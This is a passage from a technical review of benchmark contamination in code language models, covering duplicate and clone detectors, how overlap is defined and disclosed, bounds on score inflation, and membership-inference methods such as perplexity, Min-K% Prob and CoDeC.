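The LLM Decontaminator scored at least 0.97 in its developers' own test on HumanEval, where every true match was a rewording or translation of the same task. Here, 236 of the 265 true matches are variants of a task or different tasks that use the same method. Its recall of 0.17 means it found about 45 of the 265. Leaving out the 128 shared-logic pairs would raise its recall to at most 0.33, even if all 45 were among the remaining 137. The broader definition of a match therefore explains only part of its low score.

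TRACER's recall is probably lower in practice than in this test. The test pairs all had an embedding similarity above 0.5, measured with the same embedding model that TRACER uses. Matches that TRACER misses because this model gives them a low similarity score are therefore missing from the test too.

### Detectors trained to recognize clones

Another approach is to train a model to recognize type-4 clones, which do the same job with different code. In *Zero-shot Evaluation of Deep Learning for Java Code Clone Detection*, Heinze (2026) trained five such detectors on BigCloneBench, the standard Java benchmark, and measured F1 scores of 0.93 to 0.95 on it. On four other Java benchmarks, their scores fell by about 41% on average.

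The new scores are worse than they look, because a program that called every pair a clone would match or beat all five detectors on three of the four benchmarks. Two of those three contain equal numbers of clones and non-clones, so the program would have an F1 of 0.67, which none of the detectors reached on either benchmark. On the third, the best detector only matched the program's score.

BigCloneBench's own training and test pairs can overlap, because its clones cover only 43 functions, such as copying a file, and the same functions can appear in both sets. Heinze cites an experiment by Schäfer and colleagues in which one detector's F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.72 when the two sets covered different functions.

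NiCad is an older tool that compares normalized text. When Heinze varied its threshold, it separated clones from other pairs better than the trained detectors on three of the four new benchmarks. At its usual threshold, however, it found only 2% of the clones in two of them. Neither kind of tool dependably finds benchmark solutions that someone has written differently.

### Where contamination ends and learning begins

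Researchers disagree about whether shared logic should count as contamination. One MBPP task asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Olmo 3's training data include the well-known exercise of finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. If you count each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, the two problems are the same. A model that makes this connection has arguably done what we want a programmer to do.

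Spiesberger and colleagues count this pair as a duplicate, because a model that can solve the training problem has what it needs to solve the test problem. Yang, Chiang and colleagues argue that reworded tasks are contamination but leave open whether the same is true of two mathematics problems that differ only in their numbers. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish contamination from using knowledge of a test's tasks to prepare a model for them. They don't consider such preparation malpractice, but show that it distorts comparisons between models.

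The measured rate of overlap can change several-fold depending on how overlap is defined. Of TRACER's 540 test pairs, 5.4% are functionally identical. Including nearly identical pairs raises the share to 25.4%, and also including pairs that share logic raises it to 49.1%. The researchers chose pairs that were already similar, so these percentages are not contamination rates for the datasets.

Spiesberger and colleagues did estimate rates for a training corpus. They searched 1% of Olmo 3's pre-training data and all of its post-training data, then had a language model judge the closest matches. Every MBPP task had at least one duplicate, as did 75.9% of the Codeforces problems. They also sorted a sample of the duplicate pairs by type:

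| How the training example relates to the benchmark task | Codeforces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Almost the same wording | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Same problem, reworded | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Same problem in another programming or human language | 1.9% | 8.9% |
| Complementary problem | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Only the pairs in the first three rows are versions of the same problem. They make up 27% of the Codeforces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs, so a definition limited to them would exclude about 70% of the pairs. The share of benchmark tasks with a match would probably fall by less, since one task can have many matches.

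The measured overlap also depends on how many candidates the search covers. For Codeforces, 28.4% of the problems had a duplicate as their closest match, while 75.9% had one among the 100 closest matches in each dataset. Checking more candidates finds more real duplicates but also creates more chances for a false positive. False positives are unlikely to explain the 100% result for MBPP, because about 90% of its tasks had a duplicate as their closest match. MBPP consists of basic exercises, so the 100% may mostly reflect how common those exercises are.

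A training experiment gives some evidence about what models learn from such duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of the MBPP tasks, then tested it on both halves and on HumanEval:

| Fine-tuned on | Same MBPP tasks | Other MBPP tasks | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 46.4% | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Duplicates with different code | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

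Exact copies mainly raised scores on the copied tasks, which suggests memorization. The duplicates with different code also raised scores on the other MBPP tasks and on HumanEval, so the model seems to have learned something more general about programming. The evidence is limited, since each score has a standard error of three to four points. Some of the gain may also come from imitating the code of Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, which wrote the new solutions.

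For murder-mystery puzzles, however, training on duplicates of half the puzzles raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves, but not on a different set of mysteries. The researchers call this shallow generalization, meaning that the model improves on one benchmark's kind of problem but not on related ones. But Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the other mysteries, so they may have been too hard to show an improvement.

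Spiesberger and colleagues discuss the objection that such overlap is not a problem, because developers may want training to cover every common task, and the resulting model could be useful even if it generalizes poorly. They reply that developers should then say openly that the test no longer measures performance on unfamiliar problems.

Shared logic between training exercises and test problems undermines a score meant to show that a model can work out a method it has never seen. It matters less if the score is meant to show that the model can write common short functions, because learning the algorithms from other exercises is ordinary learning. Reporting each type of match separately, as TRACER does, lets readers decide which types count as overlap for a given claim.

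All of these searches require access to the training data. In *Position*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out that outsiders lack this access for most language models and that most developers publish no figures on overlap with test sets.

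## What deduplication cannot establish when the corpus is unknown

Suppose a researcher plans to fine-tune a model with undisclosed pre-training data on 50,000 Java methods and test it on 1,000 others. Before training, the researcher uses a duplicate detector to find and delete test methods that have near-duplicates in the fine-tuning set. If the detector works well, the remaining test methods don't overlap with the fine-tuning set. But the pre-training data may still contain all of them, and the detector can't reveal this because it never compared them with that data.

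Removing the duplicates may reduce the hidden overlap a little, since code with many copies on GitHub is likely to appear in both datasets. Much of the overlap can still remain, as it did in CodeTrans. Hernández López and colleagues could detect the remaining overlap only because CodeSearchNet is public.

### What developers disclose

Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, checked what 30 developers had published about their main models by September 2024. Four had released their training data, and five had published an analysis of overlap or described how they filtered it out. The other 21 had not done any of these in enough detail to meet the study's minimum standard. The researchers did not judge whether the methods of the nine that met it were sound.

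A year later, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 measures of transparency. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its evaluations. Four of them, OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Writer, had received credit for older models in the earlier study. The two studies used different criteria, so this doesn't prove that the four stopped measuring overlap.

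A developer can release a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, without releasing the training data. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) names DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba as companies that publish weights but are otherwise "quite opaque". Blankvoort (2026) points out in *Assessing data transparency* that developers also often publish a model's fine-tuning data but keep its pre-training data private. Anyone who searches only the published data then misses the pre-training data, which is much larger.

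The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. A summary might show that a developer used public GitHub code, but it can't show whether the data included a particular function.

### Searching an open corpus instead

For models whose training data isn't public, Zhou and colleagues advise searching the largest open corpus available and removing the test examples found there. They expect this to reduce the risk significantly but acknowledge that it can't guarantee a clean test.

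Suppose a model was trained on a closed corpus that contains 20 of a benchmark's 100 tasks. A researcher searches an open corpus and finds 15 of the tasks, 12 of which are also in the closed one. Removing the 15 discards three clean tasks and leaves 85, of which the model has seen 8, so contamination falls from 20% to 9.4%. But the researcher knows only that the search found 15 tasks, and can't tell whether the model saw all of them or none.

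A match in a corpus is strong evidence when the model is known to have been trained on that corpus, as with CodeShell, which was trained on StarCoder's data. DeepSeek-Coder's developers collected their own GitHub files, up to February 2023, and filtered them in a similar way, so Zhou and colleagues consider their findings only "likely applicable" to that model. A match is weaker evidence still when the developer has not disclosed the training corpus.

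A developer may also have removed a task that is in the open corpus, in which case the model may not have seen it. The developers of Qwen2.5-Coder, for instance, removed data that shared runs of ten tokens with key datasets. But Guan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) caution in *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?* that such filtering doesn't guarantee that all the evaluation data is gone.

The data behind current commercial models also differ greatly from an open snapshot of GitHub. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September 2026, gives a brief description of its training data:

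| | The Stack, the source of StarCoder's code | Claude Fable 5.1's training data |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public GitHub repositories with permissive licences | Public web pages, and public and private datasets |
| Latest material | 2022 | June 2026 |
| Text written by other models | Not a separate source | Included |
| Can outsiders search it? | Yes | No |

Anthropic also reports deduplicating the data, but that alone doesn't remove benchmark answers.

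SWE-bench came out in October 2023, so a corpus that ends in 2022 can contain the projects behind its tasks but no copy of the benchmark. A corpus collected after the release can also contain the benchmark, programmers' copies of it, and discussions of individual tasks.

Other material can reveal an answer without containing the original source file. A project's issue tracker may contain the fix, and its release notes may describe it. Tutorials explain standard exercises, and synthetic datasets can reproduce benchmark tasks in new words. A private dataset may include code that was never on the public web. Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers can also leak test questions themselves, because testing a commercial model online sends the questions to its developer, who may store them and train a later model on them.

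Even a search of the right corpus can be incomplete. Zhou and colleagues searched only 46 million of the 305 million files in StarCoder's data. They compared each benchmark only with files in its own language, so they could not have found a Python solution translated into Java.

### How far hidden overlap can move a score

A researcher who can put an upper limit on the share of tasks a model has seen can also calculate a limit on how much contamination could have changed its score. This calculation is an illustration and doesn't come from a published study.

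Let *A* be the reported score and *c* the share of test tasks that the model saw in training. If it solves a share *S* of the seen tasks and *U* of the unseen ones, then

A = cS + (1 − c)U

Now imagine the same model without that exposure. It would solve some other share, *S₀*, of the leaked tasks. Assume that its results on the other tasks would stay the same. Its score would be

A₀ = cS₀ + (1 − c)U

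The difference between the two scores is *c*(*S* − *S₀*). Since *S* and *S₀* both lie between 0 and 1, exposure can have raised the score by at most *c*, so the score without exposure is at least *A* − *c*. If exposure never lowers the score, the score without exposure is also at most *A*.

If a model scores 60% and saw 10% of the tasks in training, its score without exposure would be between 50% and 60%. If it saw 30% of them, the range would be 30% to 60%. The lower limits assume that the model solved every leaked task and would have solved none of them without exposure. If 10% of the tasks leaked, the model solved them all, and they are as hard as the others, then it solved 55.6% of the unseen tasks and would have scored about the same overall without exposure. Contamination then added about 4.4 points, compared with 10 in the worst case.

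A researcher who removes the leaked tasks measures something else, the model's accuracy on the unseen tasks alone:

U = (A − cS) / (1 − c)

This lies between (A − c)/(1 − c) and A/(1 − c), provided those limits are themselves between 0 and 100%. For a reported score of 60%:

| Share of tasks seen | All tasks, without exposure | Unseen tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.0% to 60.0% | 55.6% to 66.7% |
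| 30% | 30.0% to 60.0% | 42.9% to 85.7% |

The middle column estimates how a model with different training would do on the same test. The right-hand column gives the same model's accuracy on a smaller test, so it also depends on which tasks remain. Accuracy on unseen tasks can be higher than the reported score if the leaked tasks were unusually hard. It can also be lower without any memorization, as it was when Riddell and colleagues removed HumanEval's easiest tasks from Pythia's score.

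These limits are useful only if *c* is known to be small. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a score of 96.0% on SWE-bench Verified, with no overlap figure beside it. If the model had seen 10% of the tasks, its score without exposure would be at least 86%. But all 500 gold patches were public long before the model's knowledge cutoff in May 2026, so *c* could be as high as 100%, and the lower limit would then be zero. This calculation therefore can't rule out that the score came from memory, though it doesn't show that it did.

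The value of *c* also depends on what counts as having seen a task. Using a broad definition, Spiesberger and colleagues found a match in Olmo 3's training data for every MBPP task, which again puts the lower limit at zero.

Both assumptions can fail. Training on leaked tasks may also help a model with other tasks, as in some of Kocyigit and Yildirim's results, and the total gain could then exceed *c*. Exposure might also lower the score if the training data contained a buggy version of the code and the model reproduced the bug. In that case, the score without exposure could be up to *c* higher than the reported one.

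If exposure to a benchmark does not lower a model's score, a low score is still informative when *c* is unknown. A model that solves 5% of a public benchmark would have solved at most 5% without having seen it.

### How detector errors affect the estimate

A detector gives the share of tasks it flagged, which can differ from the share that really overlap. The correction is:

true share = flagged share × precision / recall

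Multiplying by precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by recall adds back the matches that the detector missed.

Precision should be measured per task here, because one task can appear in many flagged pairs of files. Zhou and colleagues confirmed only 29% of their flagged pairs. But they report that their detector flagged about 2% of all benchmark tasks and that 1.4% of all tasks were confirmed, so precision per task was roughly 70%. Multiplying the share of flagged tasks by 29% would greatly underestimate the share with confirmed overlap.

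The recall of their search is unknown, and this could matter a great deal. They confirmed 10.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The table shows what this would imply at different levels of recall, for a model that trained on the same data and scored 60%:

| Recall | True share of tasks seen | Lowest possible score without exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.6% | 49.4% |
| 50% | 21.2% | 38.8% |
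| 25% | 42.4% | 17.6% |

A researcher can roughly estimate a detector's recall by planting altered copies of benchmark solutions in the corpus and counting how many the detector finds. For example, some copies could have new variable names, and others could sit inside long files. The estimate would apply only to the kinds of alteration tested. An overlap count corrected with this estimate would still cover only the corpus the researcher searched, and couldn't account for how a closed corpus differs from it.

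### When comparisons survive contamination

Contamination matters less when a researcher compares two methods that use the same base model, such as two ways of writing the prompt. If both methods benefit equally from the model's exposure to the test data, the difference between their scores is correct even though both scores are too high.

Fine-tuning methods may not benefit equally from overlap with the pre-training data, because some preserve more of what the model memorized. In the experiment by Hernández López and colleagues, full fine-tuning beat prefix tuning by 28.6 points on the overlapping CodeTrans examples when the model had not seen them in pre-training, but by only 17.6 points when it had. A researcher with only the contaminated model would have underestimated the advantage of full fine-tuning by 11 points.

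Contamination can also hide part of an improvement by making some tasks too easy. Suppose we compare two methods using a model that has memorized 30% of the tasks, so both methods solve all of those. On the rest, one method solves 50% and the other 60%. Their overall scores are 65% and 72%, so a 10-point improvement on the tasks the model hasn't memorized becomes a 7-point improvement overall.

If the base models differ, so does their exposure, and there is no reason to expect the effects to cancel. One check is whether the lead is larger than the share of tasks the leading model could have seen. Suppose two models score 60% and 52%. If the leader saw at most 5% of the tasks, it would have scored at least 55% without that exposure and stayed ahead. If it saw 10%, it might have scored only 50%. This assumes the worst case, in which exposure helped only the leader. The study of 47 public models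 described earlier found that contamination rarely changed their order, so the worst case is probably uncommon, but it could still apply to any particular comparison.

The effect of a leak doesn't cancel out when a researcher compares a language model with a traditional program-analysis tool, which applies fixed rules to code and doesn't learn from training data. Zhou and colleagues call such comparisons unfair because only the language model can benefit from a leak. StarCoder's training data contained all 40 QuixBugs tasks. If a model built on StarCoder repaired 30 of them and a traditional tool repaired 20, memorization could explain the entire difference. The tool's developers may also have tuned its rules to a familiar benchmark, which would be a separate source of bias.

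### What a careful paper can report

A researcher who uses a model with closed data can't give its contamination rate, but can report enough for readers to judge the checks:

- the detector and all its settings, including the size of the pieces it compares, the similarity threshold and any bands
- the unit of comparison, such as whole files, functions or passages, and whether the search covered task descriptions, solutions or both
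- every corpus searched, with its date and the languages included
- how many tasks the detector flagged, how many of those people confirmed, and which ones the researcher removed
- the score with and without the removed tasks
- which training data nobody outside the developer could search

For example, a paper might test a model whose training data are unknown and find 12 of a benchmark's 500 tasks in The Stack's Python files. If the model scored 61.2% on all 500 tasks and 60.7% on the other 488, those 12 tasks would have made little difference to its score, but the other 488 could still have been in its training data.

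Printing a few of the matches also helps. When Zhang and colleagues searched the Pile for passages from HumanEval, they found the definition of a prime number and a list that matches the words "zero" to "nine" with their digits. For APPS, they found the alphabet and a stock sentence about the first line of the input. Readers can see that none of these gives away a solution, which they could not tell from a percentage alone.

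Zhang and colleagues argue that developers should either report overlap for every public test set on which they publish a score or release their training data. They compare this to statisticians publishing confidence intervals with their results. But developers' overlap figures are hard to compare because they measure overlap differently. Most compare runs of tokens, while OpenAI compared runs of characters for GPT-4, and developers also choose different lengths and thresholds. Zhang and colleagues proposed a standard procedure with shared benchmarks and software. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but few developers adopted it, which the researchers attribute to a lack of incentives.

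Only the developer, or someone the developer gives access, can search a closed corpus. Outside access is rare. According to Stanford HAI, IBM is the only one of the 13 companies in the 2025 index that gives external entities such as auditors access to its training data.

Someone who can search the corpus still has to decide what counts as training data. Each stage of training has its own datasets, and Zhang and colleagues warn that even a developer's internal records may not cover all of them well. A search of the pre-training corpus alone would miss a benchmark that entered during fine-tuning, so an overlap figure should be reported with the stages it covers.

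## Inferring training data from a model's probabilities

A researcher who can't search a closed corpus can look for evidence of its contents in the trained model. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probabilities of the tokens in the training text. Text from the corpus should therefore get higher probabilities than similar text from elsewhere. Researchers use this difference for membership inference, which means guessing from a model's outputs whether a given example was in its training data.

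### Perplexity and Min-K% Prob

The simplest score is perplexity, which measures how surprised the model is by a text. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every token. A perplexity of 10 means that it was about as unsure as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time.

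Most tokens in any text are easy to predict, so the average can hide the few that matter. Min-K% Prob, a method from 2023, uses only the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. If there are *E* of them,

Min-K% Prob = (1/E) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over those *E* tokens

Suppose a model reads the line `total += price * qty`. The table gives made-up probabilities for a model that has not trained on this line and for one that has:

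| Token | Not trained on the line | Trained on the line |
|---|---|---|
| `total` | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| `+=` | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| `price` | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| `*` | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| `qty` | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Perplexity | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Min-40% Prob (two tokens) | −1.84 | −0.80 |

Training lowers the perplexity and raises the Min-K% score. But a researcher with a finished model sees only one of these columns, so a perplexity of 1.9 could mean that the model trained on the line or just that the line is ordinary. To tell which, the researcher needs a threshold, and setting one requires similar code that the model is known not to have trained on.

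### Why code is difficult

Li, Wei and colleagues (*Are AI Coders Snitches?*, 2025) point out that a programming language's grammar makes many tokens predictable in any program. In Python, `in` nearly always follows `for item`, whether or not the model has seen that particular loop. Standard start-up code is also predictable, so an unseen file full of boilerplate can have a lower perplexity than an unusual file from the training data.

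Min-K% Prob ignores those easy tokens but has another problem. The researchers found that the least likely tokens were often variable names at their first appearance. These names are hard to predict whether or not the model was trained on the code, so their probabilities reveal little about its training data.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether low perplexity identifies leaked benchmark examples, using examples they had already compared with StarCoder's training data. They ranked 1,300 hand-labelled examples, half of them leaked, from lowest to highest perplexity. For all three sizes of StarCoder tested, leaked examples generally made up 40% to 50% of the 100 examples with the lowest perplexity, of the lowest 200, and so on up to the lowest 1,000. Picking at random would give 50%. Even among examples with a perplexity above 10, most were leaked.

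This was a hard test. The unleaked half seems to consist of examples that the duplicate detector had flagged but people had judged not to be duplicates, so they resembled something in the training data. The leaked half included near-duplicates, whose exact text the model may never have seen. The two halves probably came from different mixes of benchmarks, since people had rejected most of the SWE-bench matches but none of the QuixBugs ones, so perplexity may have partly separated bug reports from short algorithms. Still, a researcher checking a real benchmark would face the same complications.

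### When a detector recognises age

To test a detector, researchers need examples that a model was trained on and examples that it was not. A common shortcut is to take the first group from an old public corpus and the second from material published after the model's release. The groups then differ in age as well as in whether the model was trained on them. Code from 2026 calls libraries that did not exist in 2022, and an older model will assign low probabilities to their names. A detector can score well by relying on this age difference, then misclassify old code that was not in the training data.

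Li, Wei and colleagues collected 9,600 functions in Python, Java and C++. Half came from The Stack and DeepSeek-Coder's training corpus. They took the other half from popular GitHub projects created after the start of 2024 and from recent commits, favoring functions that call newly introduced libraries. They tested nine methods on eight code models with 1.1 to 33 billion parameters.

The results are AUC scores, which give the probability that a method ranks a random seen example above a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. On the Python functions, perplexity averaged 0.612 and Min-K% Prob about 0.61. Only ReCaLL did much better, at 0.796. It measures how much the model's predictions change when unrelated, unseen code precedes the example.

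A later revision of the study shows how much age matters. The researchers kept 600 seen functions and replaced only the unseen ones with newer code:

| Unseen functions collected from | Perplexity | Min-30% Prob | ReCaLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original set (2024 onward) | 0.578 | 0.571 | 0.786 |
| Mid to late 2025 | 0.629 | 0.613 | 0.679 |
| January to July 2026 | 0.738 | 0.737 | 0.730 |

The models and the seen functions were the same in every row, so the rise in perplexity's AUC from 0.578 to 0.738 came entirely from the choice of unseen code, not from better memory of the training data. That choice may also account for some of the original 0.578.

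Perplexity also did best on the two CodeLlama models, with AUCs of about 0.65, although Meta's public documentation does not show that CodeLlama trained on these functions. CodeLlama may have trained on the same GitHub code, but we would also expect these scores if the method were partly detecting the code's age.

ReCaLL's higher score has a similar weakness. The method places unseen code before each function it tests, and that code came from the same recent period as the unseen test functions. It shared runs of four or more tokens with those functions but none with the seen ones. The added code could therefore have helped the model predict the unseen functions simply because both were recent. ReCaLL did just as well with code from other repositories, but that code was recent too.

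Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SrDetection*, raise a different objection to dates. Programmers often copy old code into new projects, so a repository's creation date is weak evidence of when its code was written. A function from a 2025 repository may have been on GitHub since 2015, and a model from 2023 may have trained on it. Such mislabelled functions usually make a detector look worse than it is, whereas real differences in age can make it look better. Researchers can't tell which effect is larger without checking the code itself.

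### Results when the two groups match

In *OLMO-DETECT*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) designed a test to remove these differences. They used OLMo 2, a model family whose training data is published for every stage. For each of nine kinds of data, they drew unseen examples from the same source as the training data and discarded any that shared at least 20% of their 13-token runs with the training data. They then searched for a set of training examples that nearly matched the unseen ones in word frequencies, total length and, where possible, dates and quality.

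As a check, they trained a simple classifier to separate the two groups by their words alone, without access to the language model. Its AUC was between 0.48 and 0.52 for every kind of data, so the words were almost no help in separating the groups.

The researchers then tested 18 methods on four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The best average AUC was 0.68, and the 15 methods that need no labelled examples averaged 0.58. The best of those 15 was one of the oldest and simplest, which compares perplexity with how far a standard compression program can shrink the text. ReCaLL averaged 0.46, slightly worse than guessing (0.5).

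Results varied widely by type of data:

| Data | Average of nearly all methods | Average of the stronger methods |
|---|---|---|
| Python files | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Java files | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Stack Overflow | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Filtered web pages | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| GSM8K mathematics problems | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| GSM8K with worked solutions | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The code results are less certain than the others because there were only 156 seen and 156 unseen code files, and Shi and colleagues did not match the two sets by date. But the word classifier's AUC for code was 0.50, so an obvious difference in age between the sets is unlikely.

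The high scores on GSM8K suggest that these methods may still be useful for benchmarks. Repetition doesn't fully explain those scores, because the worked solutions appeared only 1.25 times each on average, while the web pages appeared nine times. GSM8K is a benchmark, and its training problems are short and uniform in style, much like the tasks in HumanEval or MBPP. Coding tasks might therefore be easier to detect than ordinary GitHub files, but the study didn't test any.

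When Shi and colleagues stopped matching the groups, the results became unpredictable. On a collection of mathematical web pages, perplexity's AUC rose by 0.29, while the compression method's fell by 0.31. A poorly matched test can therefore make a method look much better or much worse, and there is no standard way to correct the results afterwards.

Even a moderately high AUC can leave a researcher with mostly false alarms. Li, Wei and colleagues also measured what share of seen functions each method detected when it wrongly flagged 5% of the unseen ones. Perplexity detected 10.6% and ReCaLL 28.1%. Suppose a model has seen 50 of a benchmark's 500 tasks. At those rates, each method would wrongly flag 22 or 23 of the 450 unseen tasks. Perplexity would correctly flag about 5 of the seen tasks, and ReCaLL about 14.

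It is even harder to infer whether short code was in the training data. On StarCoder2-7B, perplexity had an AUC of 0.536 for functions of 100 to 200 tokens and 0.615 for those of 200 to 300. Many solutions in HumanEval and MBPP are shorter than 100 tokens.

### When someone has altered the code

A model may have trained on a near-duplicate of a benchmark solution instead of the exact text. To find out whether detectors still work in such cases, Li, Wei and colleagues altered the seen functions according to the clone types described earlier and left the unseen ones alone. These are the AUCs for StarCoder2-7B:

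| Change to the seen functions | Perplexity | Min-30% Prob | ReCaLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.608 | 0.604 | 0.830 |
| New layout (type 1) | 0.600 | 0.595 | 0.839 |
| New names (type 2) | 0.548 | 0.539 | 0.811 |
| 10% of lines rewritten (type 3) | 0.517 | 0.510 | 0.766 |
| 50% of lines rewritten (type 3) | 0.483 | 0.477 | 0.730 |
| New names and 20% of lines rewritten | 0.466 | 0.460 | 0.699 |

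Changing the layout made little difference, but renaming removed about half of perplexity's small advantage over guessing. Rewriting half the lines made perplexity slightly worse than guessing, so the altered code was less predictable to the model than code it hadn't been trained on.

This is partly because the alterations made the code less natural. The researchers replaced names with random synonyms and expanded simple statements into clumsier equivalents, which would raise a model's perplexity on any program. When they altered the unseen functions in the same way, perplexity's AUC stayed between 0.58 and 0.61 under new layouts and new names. The model's probabilities still showed about as much trace of the seen code as before, but comparing altered seen code with unaltered unseen code had hidden it.

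Some of the loss could be recovered by having another model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, rewrite each function in a conventional style before scoring it. This raised perplexity's AUC by 0.138 on average for the most heavily altered functions, but lowered ReCaLL's AUC by 0.047 on unaltered ones.

Benchmarks usually have the reverse situation, with the original in the test and the altered copy in the training data. The original would read naturally, so these drops may overstate the problem. The study also did not test type-4 clones.

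### Stronger results after recent, repeated training

Two studies report much better detection of individual tasks. Both took a finished model, trained it further on part of a benchmark, and used the rest as unseen examples. A random split avoids age differences between seen and unseen tasks, because both parts have the same source and date. But the model was trained on the leaked tasks very recently, and often several times.

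Li, Fan and colleagues' method, also called SrDetection, avoids thresholds by comparing each task with altered versions of itself:

1. Another language model writes ten versions of the task with different names and test examples.
2. The tested model calculates the perplexity of the original and of each new version.
3. If the original has the lowest perplexity of all eleven, the method flags it as leaked.

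The reasoning is that a model that has memorized a text should find its exact wording unusually easy. To test this, the researchers mixed APPS tasks with general web text and trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the mixture. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the leaked and unleaked classes:

| Passes through the data | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.8% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 88.5% | 81.9% |
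| 5 | 90.5% | 84.1% |

Ordinary perplexity scored about 34% in the same test, close to the 33% that would come from giving every task the same label. It nearly did that, because its threshold was far from the tasks' scores. In one example, the task scored −1.9 and the threshold was −21.7. The comparison shows how badly a threshold can transfer from one dataset to another, but it doesn't measure how well perplexity would rank these tasks.

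The more serious problem is false positives. Before training, the researchers removed every APPS task whose original version already had the lowest perplexity, because the models might have seen those tasks before. This left 2,112 of the benchmark's 10,000 tasks for Qwen and 4,412 for Llama. But some of the removed originals may have had the lowest perplexity for reasons other than prior exposure, and the method would wrongly flag such tasks in practice.

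The researchers' example shows how this could happen. The original is a binary search with the conventional names `left`, `right` and `mid`, which one altered version changes to `left_limit`, `right_limit` and `mid_range`. The original had a perplexity of 1.71, and the ten altered versions had between 2.03 and 2.76. Any model trained on many binary searches would probably assign higher probability to the usual names, even if this one was not in its training data.

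Results on public models suggest that such errors are common. For StarCoder2-3B, SrDetection flagged 58% of BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks that use many libraries. StarCoder2 came out in February 2024 and BigCodeBench in June 2024, so the model can't have trained on the published benchmark. If the original and the ten new versions were equally natural, SrDetection would flag about 9% by chance. The researchers interpret the high rates as possible leakage that text searches miss, but the model's preference for natural names is at least as plausible an explanation.

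Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Keep Evaluation Fair*, train a classifier to recognise how a model behaves on tasks it was trained on. Since they can't know what a closed model was trained on, they fine-tune a stand-in model on some benchmark tasks and hold others back. The stand-in generates five solutions for each task. The classifier learns to distinguish the training tasks from the held-back ones using the solutions' perplexity, their similarity to the reference solution, whether they pass the tests, and numerical summaries of the code. The researchers then apply the classifier to the model they want to check.

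The tests covered eight benchmarks, including versions of HumanEval and MBPP, and four models of 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. The average AUC was 0.89 to 0.95 when the stand-in was the same kind of model as the target, and 0.81 to 0.87 when it was a different kind, which is more realistic for a closed model.

These scores come from models fine-tuned on the leaked tasks for many passes (the paper gives both 10 and 20), whereas a pre-training corpus may include a file only once. Fine-tuning on part of the Python version of HumanEval changed Qwen2.5-Coder's behaviour substantially, raising its pass@1 on the benchmark from 48.7% to 60.4%. Perplexity alone reached average AUCs of 0.70 to 0.77 on three of the four models, well above the results for code from pre-training, but averaged only 0.31 on the fourth, Phi-2.

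Zhao and colleagues also repeated the experiment on StarCoder-3B, after a search of its training data found no sign of the benchmarks. Of the tasks the classifier flagged, 67% had leaked, and it found 65% of all the leaked tasks. It did worse than on most of the other models, but still better than any competing method on average.

The test closest to real contamination used StarCoder-7B and the 108 APPS tasks that Zhou and colleagues had found in its training data. The classifier identified more than 65% of them, with no extra training on those tasks. This is encouraging, but the figure is useful only alongside the share of clean tasks the classifier flagged, because flagging two-thirds of all tasks at random would identify about as many.

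### Judging a whole dataset

A weak sign of memorization becomes much clearer over many examples. Suppose the sign appears in 60% of seen examples and 40% of unseen ones. One example is weak evidence, but in a set of 500 independent examples, we would expect the sign to appear about 300 times if the model had seen them and 200 times if it had not, with a standard deviation of about 11 in either case.

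Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, use this advantage in a method called CoDeC. It takes each example in a dataset and measures the average log-probability of its tokens, first alone and then with another example from the same dataset placed in front. The score is the share of examples that become less predictable:

CoDeC score = (number of examples whose log-probability falls) / (number of examples)

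If the dataset is new to the model, adding an example from it to the prompt usually improves the model's predictions by showing the dataset's format and style. If the model trained on the dataset, it has already learned these, and the extra text can disrupt its recall of what it memorized. The score is the percentage of tasks that become less predictable when the example is added, so it would be 85% if this happened for 140 of HumanEval's 164 tasks. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign of contamination.

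In tests on 13 models with published training data, CoDeC separated training data from unseen data with an AUC of 99.9% across all pairs of models and datasets. The model's average loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, reached 75.7%, and Min-K% Prob reached 78.5%. As few as 100 examples gave a stable score, so even a benchmark as small as HumanEval is large enough.

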